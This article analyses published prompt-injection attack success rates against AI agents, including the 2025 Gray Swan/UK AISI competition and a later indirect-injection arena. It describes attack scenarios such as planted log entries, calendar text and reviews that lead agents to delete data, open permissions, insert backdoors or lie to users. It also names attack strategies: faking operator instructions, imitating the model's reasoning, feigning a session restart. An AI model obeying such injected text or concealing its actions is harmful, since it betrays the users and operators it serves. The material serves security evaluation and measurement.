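# Measured prompt injection attack success rates against AI agents

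## What a prompt injection success rate counts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An adversary writes text and gets it into the model's input, causing the model to do something its user or operator does not want. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for instance by reading email, running code or using a browser. A successful attack can make an agent send private files to a stranger, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

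Researchers and AI developers test how often prompt injection attacks work and publish the result as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. The published rates for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, include both 0.5% and 63%, mostly because the testers counted different things.

### How an injection works

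Prompt injection is possible because a model receives all its input as one stream of text, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent's tools return, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox. Labels mark the source of each part, but nothing in the software forces the model to treat the parts differently. The model learns in training to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in a web page, and it does so most of the time, but not always.

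In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a mild example that they built for testing. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The assistant calls its email tool, which returns the inbox, including a marketing message written by an attacker. That message contains an instruction to mark a different email, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The model receives this instruction in the same input as the user's request. If the model follows it, the attacker has kept the deadline out of the user's summary without stealing a password.

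In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task. The victim is the user, who may never notice the attack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on a large public competition, includes a case where a user got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records.

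Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the attacker was the one typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that connecting a model to outside content blurs the line between data and instructions, so letting it process an untrusted document is much like running untrusted code. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser and could be steered by instructions on that page that the user couldn't see. An attacker can plant such text on a website or email it directly to the target.

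This distinction affects the numbers because testers differ on which attacks they count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks at release, defines prompt injection as malicious instructions hidden in content, which covers only the indirect kind. But one of its two charts for the main benchmark also includes direct injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse).

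### Four measures

The simplest measure is the rate per attempt, the share of attempted attacks that worked, but it depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of tries or 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses tries, including for the 0.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned above. The competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calculated its rate per user session, which can include several messages.

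Success within k attempts measures how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed at least once in k attacks on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. A scenario is one simulated task with a defined harmful outcome for the attacker to cause. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name for this measure, since it is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed. They criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the model Llama 2, in which the new method scored 89% and the older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful prompt, while the older one had only one. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which method is better.

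Scenario coverage is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. If every scenario gets exactly k attacks, coverage estimates the chance of success within k attacks. An open competition has no fixed k. Participants attack some scenarios heavily and neglect others, and coverage can only rise as the contest continues, so it partly reflects how much effort they put in.

The last measure, the transfer rate, is the share of attacks found against one model that also work on another. Testers collect successful attacks and replay them against other models. Transfer rates tend to look high next to per-attempt rates, but they exclude attacks that failed against the original model.

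### Choices that move the number

Two testers can agree on the measure and still get very different results for the same model, in large part because of the attacker they use. Some tests use a fixed attack set, a collection of attacks that testers replay unchanged against each model. This takes few resources and tests every model the same way, but the attacks become outdated. An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a program, revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar patterns and still fall to a new one.

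Adaptive attackers also vary a lot in strength. The security firm Gray Swan makes an automated one called Shade, which Anthropic used to attack Claude Opus 4.5 while the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With extended thinking on (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts), Shade's success rate was 0% after 200 attempts. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger version. In the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals against the unchanged Opus 4.5, in the same mode and with the same number of attempts. Anthropic adds that this attacker was tuned against Claude in simplified scenarios, and expects lower rates in real use.

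Safeguards are defences added around the model, such as classifiers that screen what it reads or does. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. A rate measured with safeguards therefore depends on which ones were used, and describes the product more than the model.

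The success rate also depends on how a test decides that an attack worked. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent took the harmful action and a second judge confirmed that the agent's final reply showed no sign of it. A test without the second condition would report higher rates for the same behaviour.

Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how this affects the measured rate. Call the true success rate α. If the judge correctly flags a fraction t of real successes and wrongly flags a fraction f of failures, the expected measured rate is tα + f(1 − α). In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error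 on the two systems. The problem gets worse at the low rates that developers now often report. Suppose attacks truly succeed 0.5% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks. The measured rate will then be about 1.5%, most of it from judging error.

A success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Participants in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending a malicious email would usually know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. The bound doesn't cover attackers who can react to the agent over several turns, who might succeed more often.

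### From one attempt to a hundred

A single-attempt rate can be used to estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed if every attempt is assumed to have the same chance p of success, independent of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* showed success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the values for Opus 4.5 with thinking on as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is slightly too high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

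According to the system card, Gray Swan drew the attacks from its public competition platform and picked ones that had worked on several models, so 4.7% is the success rate for a strong attack, not a typical one. All three figures almost certainly come from the combined chart, which includes direct injections and jailbreaks. When Anthropic later reported the indirect attacks alone, after correcting some grading errors, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 16.5% after 100 attempts. Both the attack mix and the grading had changed, so it's hard to say how much of the drop from 63% each one explains. The later test also covered only 19 scenarios, and 16.5% of 19 is about three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

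The simplest explanation for the gap between 99% and 63% is that some scenarios are harder than others. The table shows three hypothetical models, each with a single-attempt success rate of exactly 5%.

| How the scenarios differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half never break, half break 10% of the time | 5% | 33% | 50% |
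| One in twenty always breaks, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The middle row looks a lot like the Opus 4.5 series. The formula works within the breakable half, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always does. The other half never breaks, so the average can't rise above 50%. The match becomes very close if 37% of scenarios never break and the other 63% break on about 7.5% of attempts, which gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts.

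The 37% of scenarios that seem unbreakable may just break very rarely. If they broke once in every 10,000 attempts, the figure at 100 attempts would barely change, but the figure at 10,000 attempts would rise to about 86%. A different kind of dependence could also contribute, since an attacker's attempts tend to fail together if they are all variations on one template.

The Opus 4.6 system card provides better evidence because it reports success rates per attempt and per scenario for the same test. Anthropic ran ten different attacks on each of 389 browser scenarios, without safeguards. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 48% of scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 73 (18.77%) did. Successes were concentrated in those 73 scenarios, where roughly a third of attempts worked.

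The same pattern appears in jailbreaking, where there is more data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attacks on several models using 159 harmful prompts. The formula held for each prompt, so the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased. For most models, the average success rate across prompts approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law, because a minority of prompts were very resistant. Consistent with this explanation, the average rose quickly for Llama 3 8B, which had no resistant group because attackers eventually broke it on every prompt.

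An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows the spread of success rates across prompts changing while the average stays about the same. They sampled Llama 2's responses to 100 harmful prompts under different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts still rose with randomness, because some prompts went from almost no chance of success per attempt to a small one, which adds up over repeated attempts.

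Without scenario-level data, a single-attempt rate gives only a range for the many-attempt rate. If attempts on each scenario are independent and have a fixed chance of success, the simple formula gives the upper bound, because repeated successes on an easy scenario count only once. The lower bound is the single-attempt rate itself. For Opus 4.5, this puts the 100-attempt rate between 4.7% and 99%, a range too wide to be much use, and an adaptive attacker who improves with practice could exceed even the upper bound. Narrowing the range requires a record of how many attacks succeeded on each scenario, which is not always available. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

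## The 2025 public competition against 22 models

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 language models. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is the main account of the results. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and developers have since replaced them, so these rates are not a guide to how current agents would perform.

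### How the competition worked

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the participant a harmful outcome to cause. The outcomes fell into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with the agent's safety rules, producing prohibited content such as scams or malicious code, and taking prohibited actions through tools.

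In one of the direct scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. The operator told it never to look up anyone except the current user. The participant messaged the agent as that user and won by getting it to hand over another patient's records.

In an indirect scenario, a user asked an agent to analyse log files, and the participant controlled a single log entry. The attack worked if that entry made the agent change permissions so that anyone could read, alter or run every file on the system. Participants didn't converse with the agent in scenarios like this. In a similar scenario with a calendar assistant, the organisers supplied the whole conversation, including a list of weekend events from the agent's search, and the participant wrote only the description of one event. The aim was to make the agent delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

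The agents appeared under code names, so participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The rules on Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page banned automated tools, so participants had to write their attacks by hand. An automated judge gave them instant feedback. Depending on the scenario, the judge was a program that checked the agent's tool calls, a vote by three language models, or both. Participants could appeal a failed attack to a stronger model, and then to a human at the UK AI Security Institute.

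Appeals could only turn failures into successes. When the organisers checked some of the accepted attacks by hand, they found ones that should have been rejected. In one scenario, participants had to make the agent speak French, which its rules prohibited, and one passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, they had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. One participant told it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, so the agent judged the price to be fair. The organisers don't estimate how common such cases were, so it's unclear how many of the 62,000 successes would count under a strict review.

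The prizes totaled $171,800, half of it for breaking as many different combinations of model and scenario as possible. A second success on the same combination earned no extra points. In its results post, Gray Swan (2025) lists five people tied for first place with exactly 924 successes each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had most likely broken 21 models in all 44 scenarios and had no combinations left that could earn points. If so, a skilled and persistent person could break nearly every combination within a month, which an average over 2,000 participants doesn't show.

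### Rates by model and by type of attack

Gray Swan published the number of chats and successes for each model. The table shows ten of the 22.

| Model | Successes | Chats | Success rate per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,259 | 92,425 | 2.44% |
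| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2,446 | 94,850 | 2.58% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 3,029 | 63,831 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

Attackers needed about 68 chats for each success against the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, and about 15 against the worst, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The gap is more than fourfold, but even 68 chats is not a lot of work for an attacker.

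Participants spread their effort unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew twice as many chats as Llama 3.1 405B, probably because people who had broken the easy models moved on to the hard ones. OpenAI's o3 joined late and drew very few chats. The organisers warn that its late entry may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because participants already had attacks that worked on other models. A later test, in which the organisers replayed stored attacks against 14 of the models, gives this some support. o3 came sixth in the competition, but in the replay it was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking as the hardest model to break.

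The paper also breaks down the success rates by category and type of attack:

| Attacker's goal | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Leak confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Produce prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adopt a conflicting goal | – | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Any of the four | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

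Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. This is worrying because agents often read content that strangers could have written. But Gray Swan used different scenarios for the two types of attack, so the tasks differed too. The medical clerk, for example, had an explicit rule against what the attacker wanted, while the calendar assistant had no rule about instructions hidden in event listings. Some indirect scenarios did include such a rule, such as one where a hiring assistant had to give the lowest score to any résumé that asked for a high one. Indirect attacks probably were easier, but part of the gap could come from how the organisers wrote the scenarios.

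### The gap between 12.7% and 3.5%

The table's overall rate doesn't match the competition's totals. Gray Swan's exact counts, 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, give a rate of 3.5%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the rounded totals, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, alongside an average success rate of 12.7%, and doesn't mention the mismatch.

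Gray Swan's 1.8 million are chats, which already look like sessions, so the paper's use of per-session success rates probably doesn't explain the gap. It would if the 1.8 million were individual messages spread over far fewer sessions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also charts per-session success rates for individual models, which range from 1.5% to 6.7%, so no average of them can be 12.7%. The table must use a different denominator or averaging method, and the organisers don't explain which.

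One possible explanation is that the table counts only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. In the later Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, counting only submitted attacks was enough on its own to raise the rate from 3.2% to 12.8%, which is almost the same increase.

The other possible explanation is that the table averages the rates of separate scenarios. Suppose one scenario breaks on half of all attempts and another on one attempt in 100. A participant who breaks each of them once will need about 102 attempts. The pooled rate is then 2%, while the average of the two rates is 25.5%. Pooling lowers the rate because hard scenarios take most of the attempts, a pattern the prize rules encouraged.

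Either way, 3.5% is the better estimate of how often an attempt succeeded. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), by the paper's lead author, gives a similar figure of one violation in every 25 chats. The 5.7% and 27.1% figures share the table's unexplained denominator, so they can be used to compare direct with indirect attacks, with the caution above, but can't be compared with per-attempt rates from other tests.

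### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

The organisers built a fixed attack set, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, from the successful attacks. They filtered these with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. The set contains 4,700, so nearly every combination had at least five attacks that passed the filter. The organisers replayed the set against 19 models, and Anthropic has since used the benchmark in a system card.

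With one replayed attack per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, and with 100 it was close to 100% for nearly all of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls this a 100% attack success rate in the introduction to the July 2025 version, but "near 100%" in the abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, which fits the results better.

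The way the organisers built the benchmark made a result near 100% close to guaranteed. It has 4,700 attacks over 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario, so a test with 100 attacks uses almost the whole set, and it counts the scenario as broken if any one of them works. For a model that took part in the competition, the set includes up to five attacks per scenario that had already beaten that model. On replay, 31% to 60% of these succeeded again, depending on the model. If five attacks each work a third of the time, independently, then at least one works 87% of the time, before counting the other hundred or so.

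The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini are more informative. Neither model was in the competition, so none of the attacks had been selected because they worked on them, yet the organisers found that the set still worked well on both. This is good evidence that the attacks weren't just exploiting quirks of the original 22 models. The evidence is limited because other models from both developers were in the competition and the replay used the same 44 scenarios. A real attacker would rarely have a hundred attacks that people had already tested on the exact same task.

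The near-100% figure shows that someone with a good library of attacks could break these agents, which the competition had already established with live attackers. Neither that figure nor the single-attack rates of 20% to 60% estimates how often a typical attack succeeds, since the single-attack rates come from attacks that had survived two rounds of selection. Replaying stored attacks is cheap, and the organisers put the cost of running the models for their transfer experiments at around $1,000.

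### Attacks that carried over

To measure transfer rates, the organisers took attacks that had worked on each of 14 models and tried them on the other 13. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred more often than those that had beaten weak ones. For example, attacks that had beaten o3 worked on Llama 3.3 70B 56% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Llama 3.3 70B worked on o3 only 10% of the time. This makes sense if an attack has to be stronger to beat a more robust model, and the organisers suggest using an attack's transfer rate as a rough measure of its strength.

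Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Attacks found on GPT-4.5 worked on GPT-4o 35% of the time, against 24% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though attacks on GPT-4o and Haiku had almost identical success rates in the competition. The effect isn't huge, and sharing a developer doesn't fully explain which attacks transfer, since the same GPT-4.5 attacks worked on xAI's Grok 2 42% of the time.

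All of these transfer rates may be higher than they would have been if each participant had faced only one model. Participants earned points for each model they broke, so anyone with a working attack had a good reason to try it on the other 21. An attack that the data lists under one model may have been written for another, or revised until it worked on several.

Some attacks also worked across scenarios. The organisers searched the successful single-message attacks for groups with nearly identical wording but different goals, and found clusters that covered at least five scenarios and two models. These were effectively templates, in which an attacker could swap one harmful request for another and leave the rest unchanged. One template succeeded in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It succeeded in only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, which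 had the highest overall attack success rate in the competition, so a model's overall rate does not reliably predict how it will do against a particular template.

The common strategies mostly involved faking the source of the text. Some attacks posed as new instructions from the operator, and variants of this approach succeeded against every model in every scenario. Others imitated the model's own reasoning to make it look as if the model had already considered and approved the request. Still others pretended that the session had restarted under different conditions.

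### Capability, size and reasoning time

The organisers concluded that more capable models were not reliably more robust. They compared the average success rate of transferred attacks against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that models with higher scores tended to be somewhat harder to break, but the organisers argue that this pattern does not hold when individual models are compared.

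Nineteen data points are weak support for this conclusion. A correlation of −0.31 in a sample that small has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to +0.17, which includes both a fairly strong protective effect of capability and no effect. Even that interval is too narrow, because several of the models are closely related and two appear twice with different reasoning settings. Dziemian and colleagues got the same coefficient a year later with a different set of models, and it was again not statistically significant.

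Comparisons between individual models are more convincing evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model robust. The organisers rate o3-mini and o4-mini as similarly capable, yet o4-mini resisted the stored attacks much better. The benchmark contains attacks found on o3-mini and none found on o4-mini, but the o3-mini attacks make up less than a tenth of the set, too few to explain a large difference. The organisers say GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o. It also does better on capability tests, but participants' attacks succeeded against it slightly more often, at 2.58% against 2.41%. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but was only a little more robust.

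The developer seems to have mattered more than capability. Anthropic's models had four of the five lowest attack success rates in the competition. One of the four was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that did far better than o3-mini despite being much weaker at science questions. Among Anthropic's models, though, the more capable ones were also more robust. That pattern would appear if capability helps somewhat and differences in safety training help more. A chart that mixes six developers would then hide much of capability's effect. The competition can't settle this, because developers don't publish enough about their training to separate the two effects.

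Giving models more time to reason had mixed results. Turning on thinking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the attack success rate slightly, from 1.61% to 1.47%, but setting o3-mini to high reasoning effort raised its rate from 4.23% to 4.75%. The organisers also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was no more robust than Google's other models, but those models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Their explanation is that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to check for attacks, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

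A plot of attack success rates against model release dates showed little or no improvement. The plot covers less than a year of releases, from mid-2024 to spring 2025, and the trend did not last. In December 2025, Zou told an audience that some recent models were making "incredible progress" on such benchmarks.

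## The later competitions on indirect injection

In the last quarter of 2025, Gray Swan ran another large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which left out direct attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Of the 271,588 attempts, 3.2% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

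Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved tools such as email or smart-home controls, 15 involved coding, and in eight the agent used a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Four of the 41 formed a pilot round, so the reported results cover 37.

The harmful action always resembled the work the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker controlled the text of an existing review, and won by getting the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted a five-star one. In the coding scenarios, the attacker might have to get an agent that was supposed to fix a bug to insert a backdoor instead.

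### Doing harm and hiding it

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. A language model scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 against the scenario's criteria. The attack failed if the response mentioned the injection, warned the user or sounded hesitant. In one coding scenario, the injected text was a comment in a build file telling the agent to run a destructive command. If the agent ran the command but said, in an uncertain tone, that the comment had suggested it, the score would be too low for the attack to count. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation, such as calling the command routine maintenance.

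The organisers added this test because users tend to read only the final reply, not the long log of tool calls behind it. Thirty-two scenarios used both this test and a program that checked for the harmful action, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

The concealment test has a large effect on the results:

| Model | Took the harmful action | Share of those that passed the second check | Counted as a success |
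|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 24% | 0.5% |

The first-column figures for the Claude models are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the last column by the middle one. They suggest that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action about four times as often as its 0.5% rate implies. In that column, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 also shrinks from seventeenfold to about eightfold.

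Which column matters more depends on whether the user can undo the harm once the agent reports it. For example, the user can still open an important email that the agent marked as read, but can't take back a customer list that it sent to a stranger.

### Rates by scenario and setting

Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%). They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of about 325 per scenario. If 0.5% of attempts had succeeded in every scenario, participants would have broken the model at least once in about 80% of scenarios, rather than 35.1%. This check is rough because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

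Attacks succeeded on 4.82% of attempts in the tool-use scenarios, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents were more resistant because the organisers built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may look more like the data developers use for safety training. If that's right, the more artificial tool-use scenarios may overstate the risk in real use. But the tasks and the harmful actions also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

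The set of models also differed between settings, because three of the 13 couldn't process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios. One of the three was DeepSeek V3.1, which participants attacked successfully in every scenario it was tested on, so the computer-use average leaves out at least one weak model. The paper says that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in tool use. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded on 1.1% of attempts in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. But the paper's figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more vulnerable in computer use, at 16.2% compared with 8.9% in tool use.

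The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the attack success rate on tool use, which is far too narrow for predicting how agents would do on other tasks of this kind. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but the 50 most active participants made about 88% of them, and there were only 18 tool-use scenarios. Different scenarios or a different group of skilled attackers could easily move the rate by more than the interval's margin of error of 0.14 percentage points.

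### Successes rose in step with attempts

The organisers plotted each model's successful attacks against the number of attempts and got a nearly straight line for each. Participants broke Opus 4.5 about once every 200 attempts, and they weren't running out of attacks by the end. The roughly constant rates also make the models easier to compare, because they don't depend much on how many attempts each model received.

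In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on the results, Dziemian (2026) writes that more effort always produced more breaks. The number of successes did keep rising, but this doesn't show that more effort would have broken more scenarios. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could keep adding successes by rewording an attack that already worked. Successes against Opus 4.5 could have kept rising at the same rate even if the other 24 scenarios were never broken.

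Somewhat surprisingly, the lines didn't curve upwards as participants learned. New scenarios arrived partway through and participants could switch targets at any time, so they may have applied anything they learned to harder problems.

Successes against a few models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, jumped when participants found templates that worked widely. The most successful template combined a claim that the model was inside a simulation with a fake control panel for that simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 versions in the data.

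Across all attempts, though, the attacker's strategy mattered less than the target model. The organisers sorted the attacks into 27 overlapping strategies, and the most successful one, faking the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time.

### Replaying attacks on other models

The organisers then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models. Even attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4 succeeded only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5.

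Dziemian concludes that an attacker who can break the most robust model can probably break all the others. This is probably partly right, since the 2025 competition found the same asymmetry. But the 44% to 81% range probably exaggerates how strong the attacks were. All 44 attacks came from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed at all, and every model may be easiest to break in those scenarios. The Qwen attacks came from a wider range of scenarios, including some in which Opus 4.5 never failed. A fairer test would compare Opus 4.5 and Qwen attacks from the same scenarios.

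The sample is also small, at 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59%, even if the attacks are independent. As in 2025, participants could reuse attacks across models, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

When replayed, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already worked on it, but this can't explain the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again, the success rate of the remaining attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been about 37%.

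So Gemini 3 Pro was better at resisting these attacks. How much better it would do against human attackers is less clear, because nobody in the competition had the chance to adapt an attack to it.

### Does capability help?

The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, was −0.31, the same as in 2025. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The paper calls the correlation weak, and Dziemian's post puts it under a heading saying that smarter is not safer.

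Thirteen models are too few to support that. The usual confidence interval for a correlation r uses the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which here gives z = −0.32. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.316 for 13 models, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.94 to +0.30. Converting back gives an interval of −0.74 to +0.29 for the correlation.

The data are consistent with a correlation of −0.74, which would mean that capability strongly predicts robustness, and with a correlation of zero, which would mean that it predicts nothing. A correlation of −0.31 would need around 40 unrelated models to reach significance. CAISI describes the finding more carefully, saying that robustness "did not correlate uniformly with model capability".

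Capability alone doesn't explain how well a model resists attacks. Kimi K2 has almost the same GPQA Diamond score as Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 85%, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. However, three models will fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the differences are smaller if the concealment test is ignored. Of Amazon's two models, attacks also succeeded less often on the more capable one, Nova 2 Lite, than on Nova 1 Premier.

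Dziemian and colleagues, like the organisers of the 2025 competition, think that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability for resisting injection. The low attack success rates for the Claude and GPT families support this, though models from different developers differ in many ways at once. Training against injection isn't enough by itself. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist such attacks, but it still did worse than the Claude and GPT models.

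Anthropic, whose models did well in the competition, had proposed it and advised on its design. The models were given random names for participants to attack them under, and the same checks applied to every model, so any unfair advantage would most likely have come from the choice of scenarios.

### Are the rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew so much about each scenario. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any default filters. An attacker without that knowledge would usually find a finished product harder to attack.

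Calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed, which were most of the harmful actions Opus 4.5 took. The rates also average over participants with very different levels of skill, so a good attacker can succeed more often than the average.

Participants also could not follow up after seeing how the agent responded. This restriction makes little difference for an attacker who plants text on a web page and never hears back, but it could matter a lot for one who exchanges emails with an assistant. The competition provides no data on how much.

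Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning turned off. The only direct evidence of reasoning's effect comes from Kimi K2, where the replayed attacks worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. If other models behave similarly, turning reasoning on would lower their attack success rates a little.

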